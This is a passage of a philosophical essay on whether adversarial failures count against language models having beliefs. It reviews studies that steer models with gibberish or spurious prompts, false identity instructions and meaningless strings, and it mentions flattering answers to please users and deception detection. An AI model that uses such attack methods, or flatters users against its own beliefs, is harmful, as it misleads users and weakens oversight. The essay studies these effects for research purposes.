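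Following the pattern earned participants fewer rewards. Those with little or no preference for either option won 28 on average, and the rest won 24.6. So the choices were not the best available, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think models based only on reward may be incomplete. But looking for patterns is a sensible way to look for money, and the intentional stance can allow for an agent who enjoys finding patterns.

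The results of the other two tasks also have ordinary explanations. In one, the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake, and the extra mistakes were ordinary slips. In the investment game, the selfish adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and gave back nothing in the last round. Confidence tricksters do the same, and their victims lose money because they naturally conclude from early kindness that the trickster can be trusted.

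Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, trained adversaries of the same kind against four language models, the newest of them from late 2024. The comparison with people is unusually fair because the attackers had no access to the language models' weights and relied on a model of past choices, as they did with people. The share of target choices rose from between 30 and 62 per cent to between 68 and 95 per cent. But in the investment game, the selfish adversary earned 273 units from people and 377 from GPT-3.5, and earned less than its opponent when it played GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 or DeepSeek-V3. When attackers had roughly equal access to both, neither people nor these models were consistently harder to exploit.

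These experiments support the access premise in one respect, because a better model of people gave the adversary more control over them. But they don't show the unintelligible behaviour that the parity argument also needs. The adversary controlled what people learned about rewards and about their partner, which should influence their choices. By contrast, a perturbation that makes a classifier label a panda a "gibbon" gives a human observer no reason to call it one.

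### Why errors may always be nearby

There is also a mathematical argument that anything that sometimes makes mistakes must be vulnerable to small changes. If it applied to people, a defender of the parity argument could know that they are vulnerable without access to a brain.

The argument comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Take a picture and add to each pixel value a random number drawn from a bell curve with spread s, which gives what engineers call Gaussian noise. Suppose that a classifier mislabels a share m of the noisy copies, where m is less than half. Then for at least half of the noisy copies, the distance to the nearest mislabelled image, measured as total change, is no more than:

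−s × Φ⁻¹(m)

Here Φ⁻¹(m) is the value below which a share m of the standard bell curve lies. For m = 1 per cent it is −2.33. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and s is 0.1, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

In a picture with 150,528 pixel values, the noise typically has a total size of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. If noise of that size causes an error once in 100 times, half of the noisy pictures are within 0.23 of an error, a distance nearly 170 times smaller than the noise.

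This is possible because random noise moves a picture very little in any particular direction. Imagine a flat boundary with correctly labelled images on one side and mislabelled ones on the other. Noise of total size 39 spreads over 150,528 independent directions, so it typically moves a picture only about 0.1 toward or away from the boundary. If the noise crosses the boundary once in 100 times, the boundary is only 2.33 times that far away, or about 0.23. An attacker who knows the right direction can go straight there. Under the theorem, a flat boundary is the best case, because with any other shape and the same error rate, the typical noisy picture is at least as close to an error.

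Making errors rarer barely increases the distance, which rises only to about 0.48 with one error in a million noisy pictures. The argument would fail only for a classifier that never erred under such noise.

The theorem applies to noisy copies, and gives a definite result for the clean original only if the boundary is flat. But Ford and colleagues found that real networks came close to the flat case. Adding noise of spread 0.08 to one photograph of a panda made a network label it "miniature poodle" once in 1,000 times. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

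People make mistakes when pictures are noisy enough, but this doesn't prove that tiny changes can fool them too, because the theorem does not readily extend to people. It assumes that the correct label stays the same however much noise is added, which is doubtful once nobody can tell what the picture shows. More importantly, it assumes that there is a fixed set of images the classifier gets wrong. A standard network has such a set because it gives the same answer to the same image every time, but a person may get a picture right one day and wrong the next.

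Suppose someone recognises every noisy picture but presses the wrong key one time in 100 because her attention wanders. Her error rate is 1 per cent, but no image is more likely to fool her than any other, so an attacker gains nothing by altering the picture. Real human errors are partly lapses like these and partly due to the picture. We can't separate the two with the theorem, so a person's error rate alone isn't enough to work out how close the nearest dangerous image is.

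A defender can reply that the theorem would still apply at any given instant, because with the brain in one exact state and the eyes in one exact position, the answer depends on the image in a fixed way. But a moment later the eyes would have moved and the neurons would have fired differently, so the nearest error would be in a different place and the attacker would have to find it again. Gaziv and colleagues met a mild form of this problem. According to their model, no single perturbation would shift the neurons in the intended direction for every picture, so each new view needs its own, which the attacker has to compute and display before the eye moves on.

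The brain's variability may also offer some protection. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that networks for both images and sounds became less vulnerable when their units responded with some randomness, as biological neurons do. Randomness makes clean and perturbed inputs harder to tell apart, though it also reduces accuracy somewhat.

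Even if these problems could be solved, the theorem would support the parity argument less than it seems to. Anyone who sorts pictures into categories has borderline cases, and a tiny change can move one of these into a different category. If a person hesitates over a very noisy picture and changes her answer when the picture changes slightly, her behavior is understandable. The panda case is strange because the picture is clear, and for clear pictures the argument depends on how human vision happens to work.

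### From a small bias to strong control

In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who helped run the human experiments, took them as a reason to fear that AI will allow targeted manipulation of people. Social media feeds already hold people's attention for hours just by rearranging existing posts. A system that generated video, sound and text for one person's brain, using their online history, could make them as addicted or outraged as its operator wanted, and Sohl-Dickstein expects that "I wouldn't stand a chance" against it.

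In this argument, adversarial examples show that someone can control a neural system with extraordinary precision. The experiments with paired images show that the human brain shares some of this weakness, since even the smallest perturbations biased people's choices by 2 to 3 per cent. Veerabadran and colleagues call it concerning that such perturbations can alter human perception, but they did not test any practical use of the effect.

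To give an attacker strong control, better access would have to produce an effect much larger than a bias of 2 per cent. The growing effect on monkey neurons and the adversaries trained on human choices are both evidence that better access helps. But no experiment has used it to make an imperceptible change greatly alter what people say they see. The large effects on people came from changes they could see or from rewards they could learn about.

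Sohl-Dickstein's worry could be fully justified and still give the parity argument little support. If a tailored video makes someone angry, or eager to buy a brand of soda, she has acquired beliefs and desires that explain what she does next. Manipulators generally want to produce such beliefs and desires. They may bypass her better judgement, but she remains at least as easy to interpret as before.

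A sceptic can therefore grant that human effects are lower bounds and still reject the conclusion. The claim that a fully informed attacker could make people's answers unintelligible is about an attack that nobody has built. Poor access to the brain explains why we lack evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. The same reasoning would let someone claim that any system would fail if an attacker knew enough about it. Photosensitive seizures show that an image can override a person's beliefs altogether, but they do so by interrupting her behaviour, not by corrupting her answers.

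This objection seems right, because the conditional is too uncertain to simply accept as a premise. But the critic of machine belief also relies on an untested assumption. If any system open to such manipulation lacks beliefs, the critic can attribute beliefs to people only by assuming that no computed image could manipulate them in this way.

For someone who treats strange failures only as evidence, even the possibility that people are vulnerable should weaken that evidence. In the earlier calculation, a strange failure lowered someone's confidence that a system had beliefs from 60 to 33 per cent, because she thought a system with beliefs had only a 30 per cent chance of failing that way. If she now thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 30 or 90 per cent, she should use the average, 60 per cent, and her confidence should fall only to 50 per cent.

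Guo and colleagues propose a more direct test that runs their daily cycle of attacking and refitting on people's answers instead of a monkey's neurons. The result would support the parity argument only if a participant with plenty of time to look called the panda a gibbon, everyone else still saw a panda, and no one, including her, could find anything in the picture to explain her answer.

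## Whether the parallel extends to the beliefs of language models

Someone who glimpses a perturbed photograph of a spider and calls it a snake has misread a picture, but her other opinions haven't changed. Nearly all the human evidence is of this kind, while the dispute over machine belief is now mostly about language models. A strange input can change what a language model asserts about the world, or even how it behaves for a whole conversation. So even if people misread pictures in the same way image classifiers do, they might not share the weaknesses of language models.

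### Misreading a question and misstating the answer

The model described earlier names Canberra as the capital of Australia but says "Sydney" when someone adds a meaningless string to the question. A critic can object that this is nothing like misreading a picture. When a person's eyes mislead her, she reasons sensibly from false information. The language model received the question exactly and still gave the wrong answer, so the fault seems to lie in the belief or in the step from belief to assertion. No experiment has found a pattern that changes what someone thinks the capital of Australia is.

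The best reply is that a string of tokens is the model's sensory input. A text-only model has no other contact with the world, and it has to work out what the tokens mean. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises the list layer by layer based on the tokens around it, so that the numbers for "sat" come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. The model can misread a sentence even when the tokens arrive intact, just as a person can misjudge what is there even when the light reaches the eye perfectly.

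How well this reply works depends partly on where the string appears. In the usual design, the model's representation of each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. A string placed before the question can therefore distort how the model represents every word in the question. A string placed after the question can't change those representations, but it can still affect how the model uses them when it answers.

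Glitch tokens fit the sensory reply best. These are items in a model's vocabulary that the model handles badly, often because they were rare in its training data. It may even fail to repeat them. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs these failures by splitting the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights, which treats the problem as one of how the model reads text.

In other cases we could ask the model to restate the question. If it restates a different question, it has misread the text, and the comparison with human perception is fair. If it restates the question correctly and still answers "Sydney", it is much less likely to have misread the text, and the error has no obvious counterpart in experiments on human vision.

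With people, we can also compare what they say with what they do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we can't do this with a purely conversational model, because everything it does is an utterance. If it contradicts itself, we have no separate action we can use to judge which statement it believed. They suggest studying models that use software tools, because these models can act in ways that conflict with what they say.

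### One wrong answer or a changed pattern of conduct

Participants who mislabeled a picture still pressed the right buttons, followed the instructions and collected their payment. A change to a language model's input can have much wider effects. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind told Gemini in its opening instructions that it was Qwen, another AI model. Gemini then kept answering as Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to make it stop without giving it strong evidence that it could not be Qwen or using prompts that resembled attempts to bypass its safeguards.

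Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was simply following orders. Telling the model to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did giving it a fictional or much less plausible identity. When they placed Gemini in invented scenarios, such as one in which it was a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, telling it that it could stop roleplaying almost always brought back its usual identity. They conclude that the Qwen instruction probably changed what the model believed, and that language models' beliefs are "far more context dependent than animal or human beliefs".

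This shows that the beliefs are easy to change, not that the behaviour is unintelligible. Instructions from developers are usually accurate, and a model has few other ways to find out who made it. Someone who woke in hospital with no memory might accept the name on her wristband for similar reasons. Once she accepted it, the belief ought to affect everything that depends on her name, because something that influenced only one answer would hardly count as a belief.

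A wide effect becomes a problem when the affected behaviour also has no pattern, as when a meaningless string makes a model name a different capital in each reply. Human conduct can break down that widely too. Cappelen and Dever (2025) mention hallucinogenic drugs, extreme stress and dementia in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models have minds. But drugs and dementia act on the brain directly, so they are more like tampering with a model's weights or internal activity than like adding words to its prompt. Something a person sees can trigger a photosensitive seizure, but the seizure only interrupts her conduct. Nobody has shown that merely seeing or reading something can make a healthy person give patternless answers about unrelated facts.

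### Two replies to the problem of instability

Instability worries interpretationists because they work out what a system wants from the goals its actions promote. If a small change in wording makes a model act as though it had different goals, it is hard to say what it wants, and so what it believes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein suggest two replies to this worry.

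One way to defend the claim that language models have beliefs is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. On this view, an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while one in another conversation is trying to write a good poem, and each is easy to predict from its own goals. This explains differences between conversations, but a meaningless string can change the model's behavior in the middle of one. A defender could say that a new agent begins at that point. But if every message started a new agent, knowing what one agent believed would tell us almost nothing about what the model would do next.

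Their other suggestion is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. This would explain why a model praises a poem when its author asks and criticises the same poem when a rival asks. It does not explain the change from "Canberra" to "Sydney", since the wrong capital would not please any user more. The suggestion also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because any statement that conflicts with a supposed belief can be explained as insincere.

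Goldstein and Levinstein offer both replies as ideas to develop and consider the evidence inconclusive. They find some encouraging evidence in bargaining games. In one study they cite, GPT-3 made more generous offers after playing the role of recipient, which suggests that it was adapting its strategy to the other player's position.

Smith and colleagues explain why such evidence is harder to interpret for models than for animals. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so if we know two we can often work out the third. We know that a hungry dog wants food, so when it runs to the kitchen we can infer that it thinks there is food there. We are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs of a language model, and have to infer them from the same outputs, which many combinations may fit equally well.

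### Predicting decisions from an inferred belief

One way to avoid this problem is to tell the model what to aim for and then check whether a single belief explains its choices. Smolin and Wilder did this with nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

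The model was asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, with the answer given as a number or on a scale. The other 13 called for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of these came in matched sets, which framed the same decision in terms of a probability threshold, a bet, or how bad two kinds of mistake would be relative to each other.

Suppose that missing a case of kidney disease is four times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. A doctor who wants to minimize the expected harm should test any patient whose chance of disease is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent. If a missed case is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33 per cent. A model that assigns a 30 per cent chance of disease should therefore order the test at the first threshold but not at the second, and it should make the same choices when the problem is presented as a bet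 with equivalent payoffs.

Real choices are noisy, so Smolin and Wilder did not require the models to follow these rules exactly. They assumed that each case had one hidden number, z, the model's degree of belief, and that z affected each decision as follows:

log-odds of "yes" = β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t)

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The number t is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β, which must be positive, measures how sharply its choices change around that point. If t is 20 per cent and β is 3, a model says yes 83 per cent of the time when its degree of belief is 30 per cent, and 8 per cent of the time when it is 10 per cent.

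Smolin and Wilder estimated a single hidden number, z, for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, for instance predicting its decisions from its stated probabilities. This is a real test because no single number would work if the model's answers to different questions were unrelated. For the most capable models, the predictions put a pair of outcomes in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

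For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of this predictive success. Wording also affected them less. When the question called the action a bet, weaker models often needed to be more confident before they would act, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. The method still worked well for capable models when Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two of the three areas and two of the three wordings, then tested it on the area and wording they had left out.

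This is better evidence about stability than an isolated contradiction, because it measures how much of a model's behaviour a belief predicts. But the questions were clear and contained no strings designed to disrupt the answers. Smolin and Wilder also dropped every case in which they could not interpret all 16 answers. This removed no cases for the strongest model, but it removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, which may have included some of its strangest behaviour. They did not give people the same questions, so we don't know whether a person's answers would fit a single belief better or worse than a model's.

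The study also bears on Goldstein and Levinstein's idea that each conversation is a separate agent. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. Some beliefs therefore seem to belong to the model in general, while others form during a particular conversation, much as two doctors with the same training may reach different views of a patient after thinking it over.

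### How often meaningless text still disrupts models

Studies from 2026 show that meaningless text can change the behaviour of language models, though how often it does so varies greatly between models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated short prompts made of unrelated tokens and measured how often a model responded with at least 20,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. The table gives their estimates for some of the models given the same kind of prompts.

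| Model | Share of meaningless prompts that set off a runaway response |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |

These figures don't measure how often users see such behaviour, because ordinary prompts are not made of unrelated tokens. Generating the prompts differently changed some estimates by a factor of up to a hundred. The figure for Claude partly reflects a safety filter, which blocked 73 per cent of the prompts in the initial sample. The open models always produced the most probable next token, which tends to encourage repetition, while Claude and GPT-5.4 ran with their providers' usual settings.

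A long response to nonsense can be intelligible. Someone who had to reply to a page of random words might spend hours looking for a code. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway responses, the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible answer, which is compatible with a search for meaning. But Eshra and colleagues also found models that wrote that they were confused, stuck or repeating themselves, or that they ought to ask for clarification, and then carried on. If we take those remarks at face value, this looks like a slip, because the model seems to know better. A critic need not accept that description, because it already assumes that the model has something like beliefs.

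These prompts also differ from the string that turns "Canberra" into "Sydney", because they contain no question for the model to get wrong. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *Spurious Prompts*. They searched for opening instructions that were unrelated to a task but changed how four open models performed on it. Some were readable and described an irrelevant character or ritual. Others were mostly gibberish, with just enough English to specify the answer's format.

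On a set of difficult science questions, the largest of the four models scored 41 per cent with the best of several standard prompts, 54 per cent with a readable irrelevant prompt and 55 per cent with gibberish. Batorski and colleagues could also push the model towards wrong answers. When they wanted it to choose a particular answer, option A, readable prompts worked almost every time, but gibberish worked only 57 per cent of the time. The readable prompts had an advantage because the researchers had built them around the idea of being first, a hint that a person might also have picked up.

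The gibberish results matter most for the argument against machine belief, because a reader would find no reason in gibberish to answer science questions better or worse. But the legible part of the prompts specified how to present the answer, and this alone may have changed the score. Prompts that Batorski and colleagues found for one model also usually had little effect on the others, so they exploit peculiarities of a particular model, as many perturbed images do. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

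### Which failures count against having a mind

Cappelen and Dever would deny that any of this shows that language models lack minds. They call the opposing reasoning the simple argument from failure. It resembles the robustness strategy, but goes straight from the fact that a model fails badly to the conclusion that it never had the ability. They reply that people fail badly too. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and wander off in the middle of a conversation, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs.

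Cappelen and Dever then consider three ways to strengthen the argument. In one, a critic could say that models fail too often to count as having the ability. An early ChatGPT model, for example, produced workable plans for stacking blocks in 1 per cent of cases in one test, compared with 78 per cent for people. Cappelen and Dever reply that later models do better, and that a failure rate depends on which tasks we choose. A model will beat the child on some planning tasks and lose on others.

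A critic could also say that the models' failures are too extreme. If someone says the capital of Missouri is St Louis, she has made an ordinary mistake, but if she says "grilled cheese sandwiches", we begin to doubt she understood the question. Cappelen and Dever answer that an extreme mistake is less worrying once we can explain it. When they asked one version of ChatGPT for the record for walking across the English Channel, it invented a man who had done it. They suggest that a system with a strong compulsion to answer every question might well do this when the question has no true answer.

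The version closest to adversarial examples is that models fail at things that should be easy. Cappelen and Dever compare these models to people looking at a hollow mask, which appears to bulge outwards like a real face. We don't conclude that such people can't see, because nearly all the faces they meet do bulge outwards and the mask is an abnormal case. What is normal for a language model may depend on its training and differ from what is normal for us.

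This reply needs a limit, or a defender could excuse every failure by calling the input abnormal. We have independent grounds for calling the mask abnormal, since we can check how many faces are hollow. We have similar grounds for meaningless strings, which make up little of the text that models learn from. The grounds are weaker for the readable prompts that Batorski and colleagues found. They are weaker still when a model changes its answer because someone has reworded a plain question, since such questions are ordinary by almost any standard.

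Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, rely less on human failures to defend AI systems. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and argue that no single scale can rank it because there are countless goals and environments. An AI system works very differently from a brain, so we should expect it to do some hard things brilliantly and fail at some easy ones. They call this "strange intelligence". On this view, an adversarial image reveals a blind spot but is little evidence of what the system can do elsewhere.

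They add that people have blind spots of their own, such as optical illusions, and that nobody takes these as proof that people lack general intelligence. That comparison is looser than it sounds, since most illusions follow rules that an observer can learn. But their main point doesn't depend on it, because we should expect an unfamiliar kind of system to make an unfamiliar kind of error even if people had no comparable weakness.

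Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is about intelligence, and it carries over to belief only in part. Interpretationists do not require a believer to make human mistakes, so strange errors alone do not rule out belief. But they do require that beliefs and desires predict what the system does, so strange errors count against belief when they make the system unpredictable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also caution that a high score on one kind of test does not prove general ability. By the same reasoning, coherent answers about kidney disease and Werewolf do not show that a model has stable beliefs about everything it discusses.

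### What someone who accepts parity can conclude

Suppose that designed inputs can make people behave as unintelligibly as any network. Then, at a minimum, the argument against machine belief fails, because its third premise would also rule out human beliefs.

An interpretationist who accepts this still has to examine how the system behaves. When it fails strangely, the beliefs ascribed to it still give wrong predictions, and she has to weigh these failures against the successes. Smolin and Wilder's results count in favour of the most capable models here, though they themselves say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

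Someone who shares Fodor's view that beliefs are inner representations will want to look inside the model instead. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. For instance, they told a model that the capital of France is New York, then asked it for the capital and let it reason before answering. To see which city its internal states represented, they copied each state into a separate run of the same model, had that run describe what the state was about, and counted how often each city came up.

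In Gemma, one of the models, the score favoured Paris by 0.45 when nobody had suggested another answer. It favoured New York by 0.22 when the false claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and by 0.40 when it came from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The internal states also affected the answers. When the researchers strengthened the representation of one answer, the models gave that answer 67 to 85 per cent of the time.

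These representations respond to evidence and influence behaviour, as beliefs should. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count any representation that guides the response as a belief, even if the model does not hold it to be true. Mentioning that New York is a city lowered Gemma's score for Paris from 0.45 to 0.34, although this gives no reason to doubt that Paris is the capital. So the measure partly reflects which city the model is currently representing. Goldstein and Levinstein add that instability is also a problem for this view, because a representation that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not play the role of a belief. They still think this view makes the question easier to settle, because researchers can inspect every part of a model.

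The parity argument only removes an objection, so both kinds of evidence have to come from elsewhere. For example, someone might argue that a pocket calculator has no beliefs because a low battery makes it display nonsense. We could correctly reply that a seizure can make a person's behaviour equally senseless, but this would give us no more reason than before to think that the calculator believes anything.

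The same kind of argument could be used to deny that people have beliefs. If any system open to such manipulation lacks beliefs, and people are open to it, then people lack beliefs. This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. An interpretationist can easily reject the first. When a friend says that she will be at the station at noon, we predict that she will be there, and usually she is. Countless predictions like this one would still succeed if we discovered a harmful image. At most, the interpretationist might admit that the pattern behind these predictions has more gaps than we thought.

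Someone who thinks belief requires inner representations must, in principle, take more seriously the possibility that people lack beliefs, because brain science could discover that they have no states of the right kind. But the fact that people can be manipulated would be poor evidence for this, since an input can disrupt a belief that a person really has. The doubt about people is therefore a problem only for those who think a believer must respond sensibly to every possible input. No finite creature could meet that standard, so it is more reasonable to reject it than to deny that people have beliefs.

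A third option is to ascribe beliefs to a model only over the range of inputs where those beliefs predict its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever describe a similar choice about a safecracker who fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, we can describe his ability more narrowly and still plan a robbery around it, but the description is useless if we can say only that he opens the locks he opens.

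If we say that a system has beliefs only within a certain range of conditions, an interpretationist should insist that we state the range before we see the system's answers. Otherwise we could say that it has beliefs except when it behaves strangely, and no behaviour could count against that. We already state such a range for people, whose beliefs we expect to guide them when they are awake and sober but not during a seizure. For a language model, the range might be plain-language questions with no gibberish added. This limit would be easier to apply than a similar one for image classifiers, because people can see gibberish in a prompt but can't see the perturbation in a photograph of a panda.

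But even with this limit, some failures count fully against the defender. If plain questions are within the range, one such failure is a model changing its answer when someone rewords a question. Readable but irrelevant instructions would probably fall within the range too. An interpretationist might then ascribe stable beliefs to the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, at least about questions like theirs, and few or none to the weakest.

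Someone who thinks belief requires an inner representation would take the limit to mark where a belief controls behaviour, and the belief may exist outside that range too. Suppose a meaningless string makes the model answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. Researchers could check whether the model still represents Canberra as the capital while the string is present. If it does, she could say that the model still believes the truth and that the string kept the belief from affecting the answer. If "Sydney" has replaced Canberra in the representation, the string would have changed the belief itself.

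An interpretationist could reach a similar verdict without looking inside the model, by removing the string and asking again. If the model then answers sensibly, she can treat the wrong answer as an interruption, like a seizure. However, people usually recover from a seizure on their own, while the string stays in the model's conversation until someone deletes it or starts a new conversation. If the model can't ignore the string after a user points out that it is meaningless, the interruption lasts for the rest of the conversation, and during that time an interpretationist has little reason to say the model believes Canberra is Australia's capital.
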